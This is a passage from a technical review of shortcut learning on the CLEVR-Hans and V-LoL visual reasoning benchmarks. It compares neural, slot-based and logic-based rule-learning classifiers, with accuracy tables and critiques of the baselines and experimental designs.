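The 2025 ResNet scored about 51 points below perfect on the test images and about 41 points below on the validation images, so the change from confounded to unconfounded images accounts for only about 10 points. For the slot attention network with the MLP, the shortfalls were 47 and 45 points, a difference of 2. Both test scores therefore mostly reflect a failure to learn the task at all, and they provide little evidence about which rule a small neural network learns when training succeeds.

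NS-CL scored 98.86% and 82.43% on these images, very close to the 98.55% and 81.71% that Stammer and colleagues had reported for the same design, so the images were not the problem. An 18-layer network was also large enough, since the one that Turan and colleagues trained on unconfounded versions of both datasets reached about 98%. The remaining explanation is the way the 2025 team trained or evaluated this ResNet. Its reported standard deviation is also odd, at 0.00 on every split. Five networks with different random starts would almost never get exactly the same number of pictures right on every split, so the scores probably come from a single trained network.

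Other researchers have published convolutional baselines for the same images. Teoh, Glocker and colleagues also trained an 18-layer ResNet in *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025). Their result is a particularly useful comparison because two of them, Kori and Toni, also worked on SAA-CBR. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) reports a CNN score for CLEVR-Hans7 as a baseline for its concept-bottleneck system.

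| Source | Network | Stated training settings | CLEVR-Hans3 confounded | CLEVR-Hans3 unconfounded | CLEVR-Hans7 confounded | CLEVR-Hans7 unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | shortened ResNet34 | 128-pixel images, Adam, learning rate 0.0001, batches of 64, 100 passes | 99.55 | 70.34 | 96.09 | 84.50 |
| De Olim Gaul and colleagues | ResNet18 | Adam, learning rate 0.0001, 100 passes | 59.02 | 48.71 | 30.96 (six classes) | 29.44 (six classes) |
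| Teoh and colleagues | ResNet18 | 224-pixel images | 93.11 | 60.93 | 90.32 | 83.54 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | CNN of unstated size | none | – | – | 69.13 (training images) | 51.43 |

(The CLEVR-Hans3 test score that Tiwari and colleagues list for a CNN is the same as the 2021 one, so the table leaves it out.)

The reported training settings don't explain the spread. The best and worst ResNets on CLEVR-Hans7 used the same optimiser (Adam, a common method for adjusting the weights), learning rate and number of passes over the training data, yet their validation scores differ by 65 points. The 2025 experiment dropped a class, which should have made its task easier, if anything. The remaining possible causes are image size, batch size, the scaling of the pixel values, the choice of which version of the network to keep, or a mistake in the code. De Olim Gaul and colleagues don't give enough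 detail to tell which is responsible. The 2026 CNN seems to have a milder form of the same problem, since it classified only 69% of its own training images correctly.

The two ResNets that did learn the confounded images gave fairly similar results. On the unconfounded images of CLEVR-Hans7, they scored 84.50% and 83.54%, about 20 points more than SAA-CBR, which had one class fewer to distinguish. On CLEVR-Hans3 they scored 70.34% and 60.93%, still below SAA-CBR's 75.13%. So a competent ResNet baseline would have reversed the result on the larger dataset and narrowed the gap on the smaller one. The large drops from 99.55% and 93.11% also show shortcut learning, which the 2025 ResNet could hardly display.

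### A slot network without symbols

Teoh and colleagues also trained a classifier that works directly on slots. Each slot is a list of 128 numbers with no named properties, and the classifier has no logical step. On CLEVR-Hans3, it scored 87.90% on confounded images and 88.76% on unconfounded ones. With images 64 pixels across instead of 128, the scores were 86.62% and 85.60%. On CLEVR-Hans7, it scored between 85% and 87% on both kinds of image at either size.

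That is better than any of the five models in the SAA-CBR comparison did on unconfounded CLEVR-Hans3, and almost no lower than the result on the confounded images. If these figures hold up, they refute the claim as worded, because a modest neural network without symbols performed better. The results need repeating because Teoh and colleagues give single percentages with no spread between runs, describe this baseline's training only briefly, and don't discuss why it didn't learn the shortcut that their ResNet learned.

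Another puzzle is that slot attention with an MLP scored 88.76% in one paper and 52.97% in another with two of the same authors. The weaker MLP may have received the slots joined end to end, so that their arbitrary order made every rule harder to learn. That would explain why its accuracy was lower on both confounded and unconfounded images, but neither paper describes this step in enough detail to confirm it.

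The paper by Teoh and colleagues is mainly about a different system, OCEAN, in which two neural agents take turns selecting slots until they agree on a class. They describe it as neuro-symbolic. On CLEVR-Hans3, the accuracy of one version fell from 78.50% on confounded images to 52.58% on unconfounded ones. They attribute the drop to slots that mix up size, colour and shape. That may be part of the cause, but the plain slot classifier also had no named properties to keep these separate, and its accuracy did not fall.

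### Whether the best model counts as neural

NS-CL came first on both datasets, so whether the results support the claim depends a good deal on whether NS-CL counts as symbolic reasoning. De Olim Gaul and colleagues call it neurosymbolic, but they also describe OC-NAL as extending that line of work with a "fully symbolic reasoning layer", which implies that NS-CL had none. Stammer and colleagues call NS-CL's Set Transformer a reasoning module but mention "truly rule-based classifiers" as possible replacements for it. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), a later paper from the same Darmstadt laboratory, classes a Set Transformer that reads predicted properties as "subsymbolic" computation, and its symbolic example is a program that solves Sudoku puzzles by search.

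Whether the 2025 results support the claim depends on what makes a model symbolic. The decision step seems the better criterion, because the claim is about reasoning. By that criterion the results contradict the claim, because NS-CL is a neural network on top of a learned table of named properties, and it beat both systems that reason with explicit arguments. If the table is enough to make a model symbolic, the results fit the claim, but they then support symbolic representation, together with the property labels needed to learn it, and have little to do with reasoning.

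De Olim Gaul and colleagues suggest that NS-CL may owe its lead to end-to-end training, in which perception and decision adjust to each other. This is doubtful, because they reused pretrained slot weights, and because the program in the 2021 design keeps only the most likely shape, size and colour for each object, and the ordinary training signal cannot pass through that choice. They suggest more convincingly that the lead may come from a difference in training data, since the Set Transformer learned from the full training set and SAA-CBR learned from at most 900 cluster centres per debate.

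A much simpler decision step can also do well. Turan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same discovered concepts as their other classifiers. Those concepts could be called symbols, but the linear classifier only adds up weighted inputs, which is hardly reasoning. With no unconfounded training pictures, it scored 90.54% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images.

### The evidence from the small drops

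The change in each system's score between the validation and test images of CLEVR-Hans3 supports the 2025 claim better than the ranking does. NS-CL lost 16 points, so it did use the confounders. SAA-CBR lost half a point, and OC-NAL gained almost two. De Olim Gaul and colleagues conclude that argumentation helps a system learn more general rules.

A rough calculation shows that the stability of SAA-CBR means something. Suppose it had classified 75% of each class correctly on the validation images and had required a grey cube for class 1. Only about one large cube in eight should be grey in the test images, so its accuracy on class 1 would have dropped to about 9%, and its overall accuracy by

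$$\frac{75 - 9.4}{3} \approx 22 \text{ points}.$$

A drop of that size would have stood out against a standard deviation of about two points, so SAA-CBR probably made little use of the colour. OC-NAL's result on the larger dataset doesn't support the same conclusion, because its accuracy was already at chance and had no room to fall. Non-symbolic systems can have small drops too. The slot attention network with the MLP lost only two points on CLEVR-Hans3.

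SAA-CBR and that MLP also make the fairest comparison in the experiment, because both build on a slot module trained separately from the decision step. SAA-CBR scored 22 points higher on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images, but nearly all of that advantage depended on its combined features. An experiment in the paper's appendix removed parts of SAA-CBR one at a time. It scored 74.30% without the support relations and 68.04% without the filter for uncertain objects. Without the combined features it scored 54.68%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. That score is about the same as the MLP's, so argumentation over single properties did no better than a small neural network.

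The paper's examples of these features are "large cube", "large cylinder", "small sphere" and "small metal cube". They omit the colour of the large cube and the material of the small sphere, which are the two confounders. A system that uses such features cannot take either shortcut, however it reasons. De Olim Gaul and colleagues tuned the combinations for each debate, but they don't list the final ones or explain how they chose them. Accuracy on confounded images gives no clear reason to prefer "large cube" to "large grey cube". If someone who knew the class rules supplied the candidates, SAA-CBR received information about the rules that the ResNet did not.

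Removing a confounder from the input also helps a neural decision step. *Neural Concept Binder* reports that, for a Set Transformer trained on confounded CLEVR-Hans3 images, setting the entries for "grey" to zero reduced the effect of the confounder more than penalising the network's explanations did. De Olim Gaul and colleagues don't report training an MLP on counts of the combined features that SAA-CBR uses, so their results don't separate the effect of the argumentation from that of the features. With those counts as input, identifying class 1 would only require checking that two of them are above zero, which a small network can learn easily.

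### The untested clause about scale

The researchers trained only one size of ResNet and didn't enlarge any of the other networks, so they didn't test whether a bigger model would have done better.

A comparison with the 2021 results suggests that the 2025 ResNet did not do worse because it was too small. Going by the published designs, the 18-layer ResNet used in 2025 has about 11 million weights. The shortened 34-layer ResNet from 2021 has only about 8 million, yet it did better on every split.

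*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests ResNets of different depths on a CLEVR task that requires them to handle familiar properties in new combinations. All the networks got nearly every training picture right. In one setting, accuracy on the new combinations rose from 24.7% with 18 layers to 34.1% with 50 and 39.4% with 152, but pretraining lowered it, to 16.1% for the 152-layer network. In another setting, every ResNet from 18 to 152 layers scored zero. The task is not CLEVR-Hans, however, so it is still an open question whether a deeper ResNet would rely less on the grey cube.

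## Logical rule learners on the same scenes: what keeps them off the shortcut

The 2025 comparison left out a family of logic-based systems from Darmstadt, where CLEVR-Hans also comes from. The best of them classify more than 97% of the unconfounded CLEVR-Hans3 images correctly, about the same share as for the confounded images. The best ResNet trained on the same confounded images reached 70%.

These systems are rule learners, programs that search for logical rules that separate positive from negative examples. Traditional rule learners require every fact to be either true or false. The Darmstadt systems are called differentiable because their truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which lets gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjust the weight of each rule.

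### From a picture to a weighted rule

*Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (Shindo, Dhami and Kersting, 2021) introduced NSFR, the earliest of these systems. Its first stage is slot attention trained on property labels, as in the object-based network of 2021. Each slot produces 19 numbers: one for whether it holds an object, three for position, and 15 for the possible shapes, sizes, materials and colours. The program treats the 15 property numbers as probabilities of facts, such as "object 3 is a cube".

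A rule for class 1 then looks like this:

$$\text{class1}(X) \leftarrow \text{in}(O_1, X),\ \text{large}(O_1),\ \text{cube}(O_1),\ \text{in}(O_2, X),\ \text{large}(O_2),\ \text{cylinder}(O_2)$$

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". $X$ is the picture, and $O_1$ and $O_2$ stand for any objects in it. The program tries every way of filling in $O_1$ and $O_2$ and multiplies the probabilities of the conditions each time. It combines the resulting products $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with a smooth version of the maximum,

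$$\gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{p_i/\gamma},$$

which is close to the largest product when $\gamma$ is small. Suppose one object is large with probability 0.99 and a cube with probability 0.97, and another is large with probability 0.98 and a cylinder with probability 0.95. If both objects certainly exist, this pair gives $0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 0.89$. Unless another pair does better, that is roughly the probability that the picture belongs to class 1.

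In NSFR, people write the rules and the system only applies them. Two successors by Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues learn the rules from labelled pictures: αILP (*αILP*, 2023) and NEUMANN (*Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, 2023). Both start from a very general rule, such as "the picture contains an object", and add conditions step by step. If the positive pictures all contain a red cube, for example, the first step might produce "contains a red object", "contains a blue object" and "contains a yellow object". The first of these fits the labels best, and a later step can add "cube" to it.

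The conditions come from a fixed vocabulary of properties and relations. The researchers also write "mode declarations", which restrict how rules may use that vocabulary, and the program discards any candidate rule that violates them.

αILP scores each candidate by adding up the probabilities it gives to the positive pictures, then refines the few with the highest totals. NEUMANN gives all candidates the same weight and computes how the classification error $L$ would change if each weight $w_i$ rose slightly. The score of candidate $i$ is

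$$s_i = -\sum \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i},$$

summed over batches of pictures. A single backward pass through the system scores every candidate in a batch, which saves a lot of computing time. NEUMANN then adds random noise to the scores before it picks the candidates to refine, so a weaker one sometimes gets a chance. At the end, both systems give the collected rules random starting weights and adjust them by gradient descent to reduce the error on positive and negative pictures.

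### Supplied rules and learned rules

NSFR scored 98.18% on the confounded validation images of CLEVR-Hans3 and 98.40% on the unconfounded test images. It could hardly have taken the shortcut, because it was given the correct rules. Shindo and colleagues call NSFR robust to confounded data "if the classification rules are available". The remaining errors probably come from the slot module misidentifying objects.

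On CLEVR-Hans7, NSFR was given the true class rules and scored 92.19% on the test images. The object-based network of 2021 had to learn its decision step from confounded pictures and reached 90.97%, so having the rules added little more than a point. With feedback on properties, that network outperformed NSFR, reaching 94.96%. The complete class rules are a bigger hint than this feedback, although the NSFR paper correctly points out that the feedback gave the network extra information about explanations.

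αILP provides a fairer test. Its slot module had the same kind of pretraining on property labels as the 2021 network's, and it learned its rules from the same confounded pictures. Even the 500 pictures it used to generate candidate rules came from the confounded validation set. According to the comparison by Tiwari and colleagues, αILP scored 97.5% on both the training and the test images of CLEVR-Hans3, and NEUMANN scored 96.7% and 97.4%. The 2021 network had managed only 81.71% on the test images.

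αILP and the 2021 network had very similar perception and property labels, but αILP made its decisions with weighted rules and the network used a Set Transformer. Most of the 16-point difference on the test images therefore probably comes from the decision step. This comparison supports the 2025 claim better than anything in the 2025 experiment itself. It shows that a logical rule learner can have a more suitable inductive bias than one particular neural network, though other neural decision steps might also have a suitable one.

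### Why "grey" drops out of the rule

The intended rule, "a large cube and a large cylinder", contains four property conditions: large, cube, large and cylinder. The shortcut rule, "a large grey cube and a large cylinder", adds a fifth, grey. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well, so a learner that prefers the shorter rule in such cases will choose the intended one.

The experiment with perfect perception confirms that the shorter rule fits the training labels. Tiwari and colleagues gave a differentiable rule learner the true properties of every object, and it classified 100% of the training and test images in CLEVR-Hans3 correctly. The learned rule cannot have required a grey cube, because such a rule would have missed most of class 1 in the test images.

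The training error that αILP and NEUMANN minimise has no term for the length of a rule. A preference for short rules can still arise from the way the systems multiply probabilities. Suppose the slot module assigns probability $q$ to every property that an object really has. A correct rule with $k$ property conditions then gives a class 1 picture the probability $q^k$, and the picture contributes

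$$-\ln q^k = k\,(-\ln q)$$

to the training error. With $q = 0.98$, that is 0.081 for the rule with four conditions and 0.101 for the rule with five. Every additional condition raises the error on class 1 pictures, even when the condition is true of all of them. αILP's search score leans the same way, because multiplying by another number below 1 can never raise the total over the positive pictures.

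Requiring grey also reduces false alarms on near misses, such as a large red cube next to a small cylinder in a class 2 picture. The rule already gives such pictures a low probability, so the harm on class 1 probably outweighs this benefit, but this depends on the data.

When perception is perfect, $q$ equals 1 and the two rules have the same error. The rule learner with perfect perception still avoided grey, so the multiplication can't be the whole explanation. The search order may also contribute, since a search that moves from general to specific rules reaches rules with four conditions before rules with five. The mode declarations may have helped too.

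A rule learner could also search in the other direction, starting from a full description of one class 1 picture and removing only the conditions that some other class 1 picture violates. Every class 1 training picture contains a large grey cube, so the learner would keep "grey" and learn the shortcut, even though it would be just as symbolic as αILP.

Rule length doesn't rule out every shortcut in CLEVR-Hans3, either. The rule "a grey cube and a large cylinder" also has four conditions and is true of every class 1 training picture. A learner can reject it because some pictures in other classes contain both a small grey cube and a large cylinder. If the filler objects are random, this should happen in a few per cent of the pictures in those classes. A dataset designer could easily remove this evidence by using fewer random fillers.

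### When the shortcut is the shorter rule

Suppose every class 1 picture, and no other, contained a grey object. The rule "contains a grey object" would then fit all the training labels with a single condition. With $q = 0.98$, it would add 0.020 per class 1 picture to the training error, a quarter of what the intended rule adds. The same preference that led αILP to the intended rule would now lead it to the shortcut. ColorMNIST's coloured digits are a similar case, because "red" is one condition, while describing the shape of a 7 would take many.

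A preference for short rules works on CLEVR-Hans because of how its designers added the confounders. In each case, they took an object already in the class rule and gave it one more property, such as "metal" for the small sphere. The shortcut is always the intended rule plus one condition, so preferring the shorter rule always selects the intended one. But in photographs, the confounder is often separate from the object, such as the grass under a cow, and "grass" may well be simpler than any definition of a cow.

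The length of a rule also depends on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had a single term for "large grey cube" but none for "large cube", the shortcut would take three conditions and the intended rule four. Whoever chooses the terms therefore influences which rule the learner selects.

A vocabulary can even contain most of the answer. For CLEVR-Hans7, the NSFR vocabulary includes the predicates "has three spheres on the left side" and "has three metal cylinders on the right side", which nearly define two of the classes. The researchers also trained the relations "left side", "right side" and "in front of" on thousands of labelled examples before applying the rules.

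The same issue affects Kandinsky patterns, another test the researchers used. These are simple drawings of coloured circles, squares and triangles, which count as positive if they follow a pattern such as "two objects are close together". Shindo and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on six patterns. It classified every training picture correctly, but only 51% to 57% of the test pictures, where guessing would give 50%. A neural classifier that used an object detector's output did better on most patterns, reaching 98% on the easiest, but got only 51% on a pattern that required counting nine circles by colour. NSFR reached at least 95% on all six.

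These pictures had no planted confounder, so the ResNet's failure looks like plain overfitting, which means fitting the training pictures in ways that don't carry over to new ones. NSFR had the correct rules from the start. αILP learned its rules and classified four patterns perfectly, but the researchers had already trained its "close by" predicate on 10,000 drawings made to teach that concept. Learning the rule for the pattern "two objects are close together" then took little more than selecting that predicate. The ResNet had to learn both the concept and the rule from the class labels.

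### The cost in labels

A slot module like αILP's needs many property labels. CLEVR has 70,000 training pictures, with perhaps six or seven objects in an average scene and four properties per object. Labelling every picture would take well over a million labels, compared with 9,000 class labels for a ResNet on CLEVR-Hans3. Tiwari and colleagues built D-OCB (Dynamic Orthogonal Concept Bottleneck) to reduce the number of property labels needed.

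D-OCB also divides the picture among slots, but it splits the representation of each slot into separate parts for shape, colour, size and material. During training, it minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{orth}}.$$

The first measures how badly the system rebuilds the picture, which requires no labels. The second measures errors in the predicted properties on the few labelled pictures. The third penalises correlations between the parts, so that the part for shape is less likely to contain information about colour. Every few passes through the data, the system moves capacity from properties it has learned well to those it still gets wrong. A separate differentiable rule learner then takes the predicted properties as input.

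The table gives accuracy in per cent from the comparison by Tiwari and colleagues. The models were trained on confounded images and tested on unconfounded ones. "DINO" means that D-OCB started from the features of DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on a huge collection of images. "CNN" means that it used an ordinary convolutional network instead.

| System | Pictures with property labels | CLEVR-Hans3 training | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 training | CLEVR-Hans7 test |
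|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αILP | 100% | 97.5 | 97.5 | – | – |
| NEUMANN | 100% | 96.7 | 97.4 | – | – |
| D-OCB, DINO | 1% | 72.8 | 71.2 | 80.9 | 78.6 |
| D-OCB, DINO | 5% | 98.2 | 97.0 | 90.6 | 87.6 |
| D-OCB, DINO | 15% | 98.7 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 89.1 |
| D-OCB, CNN | 1% | 36.0 | 35.3 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| D-OCB, CNN | 15% | 73.9 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| D-OCB, CNN | 75% | 98.3 | 97.3 | 92.3 | 87.3 |
| Rule learner given the true properties | 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 93.6 |

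With DINO and object-property labels on only 5% of the images, D-OCB almost matches αILP and NEUMANN. For CLEVR-Hans3, that is 450 images with six or seven objects each and four properties per object, or about 12,000 labels, which is still more than the total number of class labels.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute D-OCB's resistance to confounders to the separation of perception from logic. They argue that training both together makes the perception module more likely to mix up properties and exploit misleading correlations. Their own table gives this explanation little support. Tiwari and colleagues describe αILP and NEUMANN as end-to-end systems, yet neither lost any accuracy on the unconfounded images. The 2021 object-based network kept a separately pretrained slot module but still took the shortcut. αILP, NEUMANN and D-OCB have the search for rules in common.

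### Concept supervision as a rival explanation

The property labels cover "grey" as thoroughly as "large" and "cube", so they don't show which properties matter. Since the 2021 network had the same kind of labels and still relied on grey, the labels can't explain αILP's advantage over it.

Property labels may account for much of the rule learners' advantage over a ResNet. With the CNN and labels on 1% of the pictures, D-OCB scored 35.3% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The rule learner was the same type as in the other D-OCB runs, but the facts it received were unreliable. With labels on 15% of the pictures, D-OCB reached 72.5%, only about two points more than the 2021 ResNet, which had no property labels. The ResNet relied on the shortcut, whereas D-OCB with the CNN was wrong about a quarter of the time on both kinds of image.

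Rules that join several conditions are sensitive to errors in perception. If the system reads each property correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four properties for class 1 right in only 66% of cases. With 98% accuracy on each property, that rises to 92%. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reports the same sensitivity with Popper, a rule learner that uses ordinary true-or-false logic. One of the test rules was "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which is the rule for class 3 in CLEVR-Hans. With labels on 1% of the pictures, Popper ran out of time before finding this rule, and it needed labels on more than 25% to succeed.

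Colour was the hardest property to learn from few labels. In that paper, 1% of the labels gave 88% accuracy for size and 71% for shape, but only 22% for colour. D-OCB was also weak on colour in ordinary CLEVR scenes, with 37% accuracy even when it used DINO. A system that can barely tell colours apart can't rely much on a grey cube as a shortcut, so the small gaps between training and test accuracy with 1% of the labels aren't evidence that it found good rules.

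One comparison that holds the labels fixed favours logic. On ordinary CLEVR scenes, Tiwari and colleagues fed D-OCB's predicted properties to several decision steps and averaged the accuracy over five rules. With the CNN and 15% of the labels, the differentiable rule learner reached 97.0% and a neural reasoning module 71.0%. But the neural module still reached only 71.2% with 75% of the labels, so something other than perception was limiting it. The Set Transformer of 2021 did far better on CLEVR-Hans, so this module is a weak representative of neural decision steps.

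### Pretraining as another rival explanation

D-OCB's best results with few labels depend on DINO. With 15% of the labels, replacing DINO with the CNN lowered accuracy on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images from 98.4% to 72.5%. The property labels and the rule learner stayed the same, so the 26-point drop comes from losing the pretrained network. The CNN needed labels for 75% of the pictures (6,750 scenes) to reach similar accuracy.

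The comparison lacks a plain classifier trained on DINO's features with class labels only, so we can't tell how much of the 98.4% depends on the rules. DINO's features might separate shape and size from colour well enough for an ordinary classifier to rely less on grey, or the classifier might take the same shortcut as the ResNet.

Even at 1%, or 90 labelled pictures, D-OCB with DINO averaged 71.2% on the test images, but the standard deviation between runs was 18 points. On CLEVR-Hans7, where 1% is 210 pictures, the average was higher and the standard deviation was under 3 points.

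### Where the logical systems fall behind

On CLEVR-Hans7, the logical systems lose most of their lead. D-OCB's best test score is 89.1%, against 84.5% for the 2021 ResNet with class labels alone. The object-based network, which has imperfect perception and a neural decision step, beat the rule learner that had the true properties of every object and scored 93.6%, but only with feedback on properties.

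The rule learner with the true properties also misclassified about 6% of its own training pictures. If all those errors fell in one of the seven classes, they would make up about 40% of that class's pictures. The program probably couldn't express or find some of the rules. Some CLEVR-Hans7 classes depend on counting and position, and a rule that starts from "there is an object such that" can express "at least three" only by referring to three different objects. Confounding isn't the cause, since the score barely changed between training and test images.

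The tests with Popper point to a similar limitation, since it succeeded only on rules that fit its language. Tiwari and colleagues report that, with property labels on 15% of the pictures, Popper got a perfect F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) for rules such as "a blue sphere and a yellow cube". It scored zero for "exactly two metal objects" and "all spheres are blue", even with the true properties as input, while a decision tree given the true properties solved the counting task perfectly. Popper's perfect scores are a little puzzling, because the perception module got only 79% of the colours right, and a correct rule applied to wrong colours should make mistakes. The scores may measure whether Popper found the right rule rather than how well the rule classified pictures.

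### Concepts without labels

*Neural Concept Binder* tries to obtain the symbols without any property labels. Its first part divides each slot into blocks (16 for CLEVR) and learns by reconstructing images. Ideally, one block represents shape, another colour, and so on. The second part handles each block separately, grouping similar values from many objects into numbered clusters. To describe a new object, the system finds the nearest stored example in each block and records its cluster, producing a short list of codes such as C4, H5 and K5.

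These codes keep most of the information about an object's properties. A decision tree trained on 2,000 labelled examples could read the properties from the codes with 97% accuracy, and one trained on 20 examples reached 89%. The codes also work as input for a symbolic program. In a test on Sudoku puzzles with pictures of solids in place of digits, the system was given ten example pictures per digit. A solver using the codes completed about half of the puzzles, compared with about 61% when it used a slot module trained on property labels. One misread picture among the 51 in a puzzle is enough to make it unsolvable.

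However, the codes don't match human terms one to one. In one trained model, three codes stood for grey, and a fourth covered both grey and red. A person has to look at example pictures to find out what a code means, so the method mostly postpones the need for human knowledge. Because of this mismatch, the number of conditions in a rule also has little to do with how simple the rule seems to people.

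Discrete codes on their own did not prevent the shortcut. A Set Transformer trained on them, using a confounded version of CLEVR-Hans3 in which each class depends on a single object, scored 99.22% on confounded images and 79.29% on unconfounded ones. If all the additional errors were in class 1, accuracy on that class would have been below 40%. In this version, "a large cube" and "a large grey object" both have two conditions, so preferring short rules wouldn't necessarily have helped.

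Neural networks can also leave out unnecessary conditions. In a version without confounders, grey was part of the class definition, and the three classes required a large grey cube, a small metal cube and a large blue sphere. According to the explanations of one trained model, the Set Transformer relied mainly on "a large grey object", "a small cube" and "a blue sphere". Each omits one property of the true rule, and for the first class the network kept the colour and dropped the shape. The researchers ignored properties whose influence fell below a threshold, so the missing ones may still have played a small part. But the network seems to have used about as many properties as it needed, without any built-in logic.

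The paper doesn't test a logical rule learner on these codes with confounded pictures. In that experiment, the rule learner and a Set Transformer would work from the same concepts, obtained without property labels. The results would show whether αILP keeps its advantage when nobody has chosen the vocabulary in advance.

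## The V-LoL train puzzle: more training images, and tests that alter the scene

The rules of CLEVR-Hans3 only require certain objects to be present. *V-LoL* (Helff, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) tests rules about order, number and alternatives by turning a 1980 logic puzzle by the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski into pictures. The puzzle has ten toy trains, five heading east and five heading west, and the task is to find a rule that separates the two groups. V-LoL, short for Visual Logical Learning, draws thousands of such trains in the style of CLEVR. Because a program draws the pictures, researchers can also change one feature of a train and check whether a trained classifier changes its answer accordingly.

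### Three rules for sorting trains

Each picture shows a locomotive pulling two to four cars. A car is long or short, comes in one of five colours, and has two or three axles. It has solid walls or railings, and either one of four kinds of roof or none. It carries up to three loads of one kind, such as barrels or golden vases. The generator uses a logical rule to sort the trains into two classes and keeps the classes equal in size, so guessing scores 50%.

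The main rule, "Theory X", comes from a 1994 contest called the new East-West Challenge. A train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car, or if a car with a barrel is somewhere behind a car with a golden vase:

$$\text{east} \leftarrow \exists\, C_1, C_2:\ \big(\text{short}(C_1) \wedge \text{closed}(C_1)\big) \vee \big(\text{vase}(C_1) \wedge \text{barrel}(C_2) \wedge \text{behind}(C_2, C_1)\big).$$

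The numerical rule requires a car whose position in the train equals both its number of loads and its number of axles. Every car has two or three axles, so the only cars that qualify are a second car with two loads and two axles or a third car with three of each. A classifier could learn these as two visual patterns, without doing arithmetic.

A train satisfies the complex rule if it has at least one of the following: a car whose position number is smaller than both its number of axles and its number of loads; three cars of different colours; or a short car and a long car of the same colour, where the short car's position number is smaller than the long car's number of axles.

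Helff and colleagues did not plant a confounder, but their default trains follow the conventions of Michalski's originals, which restrict the features that can occur together. For example, only short cars carry golden vases or have peaked roofs. Colour seems to have replaced Michalski's car shapes, since every other feature has its own counterpart in the originals. If so, all long cars have the same colour, and cars of two other colours (grey and red, going by the order of the lists) are always short and closed. A grey car would then guarantee an eastbound train, although Theory X does not mention colour.

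### What each system had to work with

The three neural networks tested were an 18-layer ResNet, EfficientNet (another convolutional network) and a vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and relates them through attention. All three started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, then trained for 25 passes through a set of pictures labelled only "eastbound" or "westbound".

The logical systems were αILP (the differentiable rule learner from Darmstadt) and two programs that use ordinary true-or-false logic, Aleph and Popper. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022), an introduction to rule learning, describes four systems, including Aleph, which dates from 2001. In its standard form, Aleph picks one positive example, here an eastbound train, and lists the facts about it. It then searches for a rule, made by combining some of those facts, that fits many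 eastbound trains and few westbound ones. It sets aside the trains that fit the rule and starts again with one of the remaining eastbound trains.

Popper (2020) proposes a complete set of rules and tests it on the examples, trying small sets before large ones. If a set covers a westbound train, it is too general, so Popper also rules out all more general sets. If a set misses an eastbound train, it is too specific, so Popper also rules out all more specific ones.

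For perception, the researchers adapted Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines and names the objects in a picture. They trained it on 10,000 pictures of trains, labeled with the trains' parts and their features, and it reached about 99% accuracy on the default kind of train. They also ran Aleph and Popper on the true features to see how well the programs would do with perfect perception.

The logical systems therefore had far more labels than the neural networks. The researchers also gave αILP a hint by setting it to learn two rules for Theory X, the correct number. The experiment did not include a neural classifier that used the detector's output, so it does not separate the benefit of logic from that of the extra labels.

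### From 100 pictures to 8,000

The table shows accuracy on Theory X, in per cent, for new trains of the same kind as those used in training. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Network | 100 training images | 1,000 training images | 8,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75.15 | 87.32 | 99.63 |
| EfficientNet | 74.41 | 90.43 | 99.86 |
| Vision transformer | 63.11 | 84.40 | 97.17 |

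An ordinary ResNet trained on 8,000 pictures and their class labels sorted these trains almost perfectly, without a table of features or a logical step. With 1,000 pictures, the networks did much worse on the numerical and complex rules, but with 10,000 they improved substantially on these too.

Helff and colleagues attribute the networks' difficulties mainly to reasoning, partly because the networks scored about the same on simpler pictures made of plain building blocks. Another of their experiments suggests that perception was also a problem. They trained a ResNet18 to name the features of the cars directly, and the results were unsatisfactory with 100 or 1,000 pictures and much better with 8,000. A network that learns only from the direction of each train gets much less information per picture, so its score of 87% with 1,000 pictures may partly reflect trouble telling a vase from a barrel.

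The logical systems needed fewer class labels. With 100 labelled trains, αILP was the most accurate system on Theory X and on the complex rule, and it was more accurate than with 1,000. But this comparison leaves out the 10,000 annotated pictures used to train the detector.

The accuracy of αILP and Popper fell when the training set grew to 10,000 pictures, and some of Popper's runs failed because of endless loops and unstable code. Aleph's running time and memory use grew exponentially with the amount of data, according to Helff and colleagues. These problems are partly faults of particular programs, and better software might fix them. Still, in the 2023 comparison, only the neural networks made good use of the larger training set.

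The logical systems had other weaknesses. αILP did poorly on the numerical rule at every training size, and the researchers suspect its mode declarations or settings were the cause. Popper failed to learn the complex rule from the detector's output, although it could fit the same data when given the true features. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels, Popper fell close to chance, and the neural networks were affected slightly less than the systems built on Aleph and Popper. Aleph with the detector was the most reliable system across all the tests.

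### Swapped loads and missing roofs

A network that scores 99.63% on familiar kinds of trains may not have learned Theory X, so Helff and colleagues edited test pictures in two ways. First, they took westbound trains with a barrel in front of a golden vase and swapped the two loads, which makes the trains eastbound because the vase is now in front of the barrel. Second, they took eastbound trains with a vase in front of a barrel, both in closed cars, and removed all the roofs. These trains stay eastbound because the order of the loads has not changed.

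The figures are the percentages of trains that each system classified correctly before and after the change.

| System | Before swap | After swap | Before roof removal | After roof removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.41 | 30.02 | 99.35 | 29.43 |
| EfficientNet | 84.10 | 45.89 | 99.67 | 49.36 |
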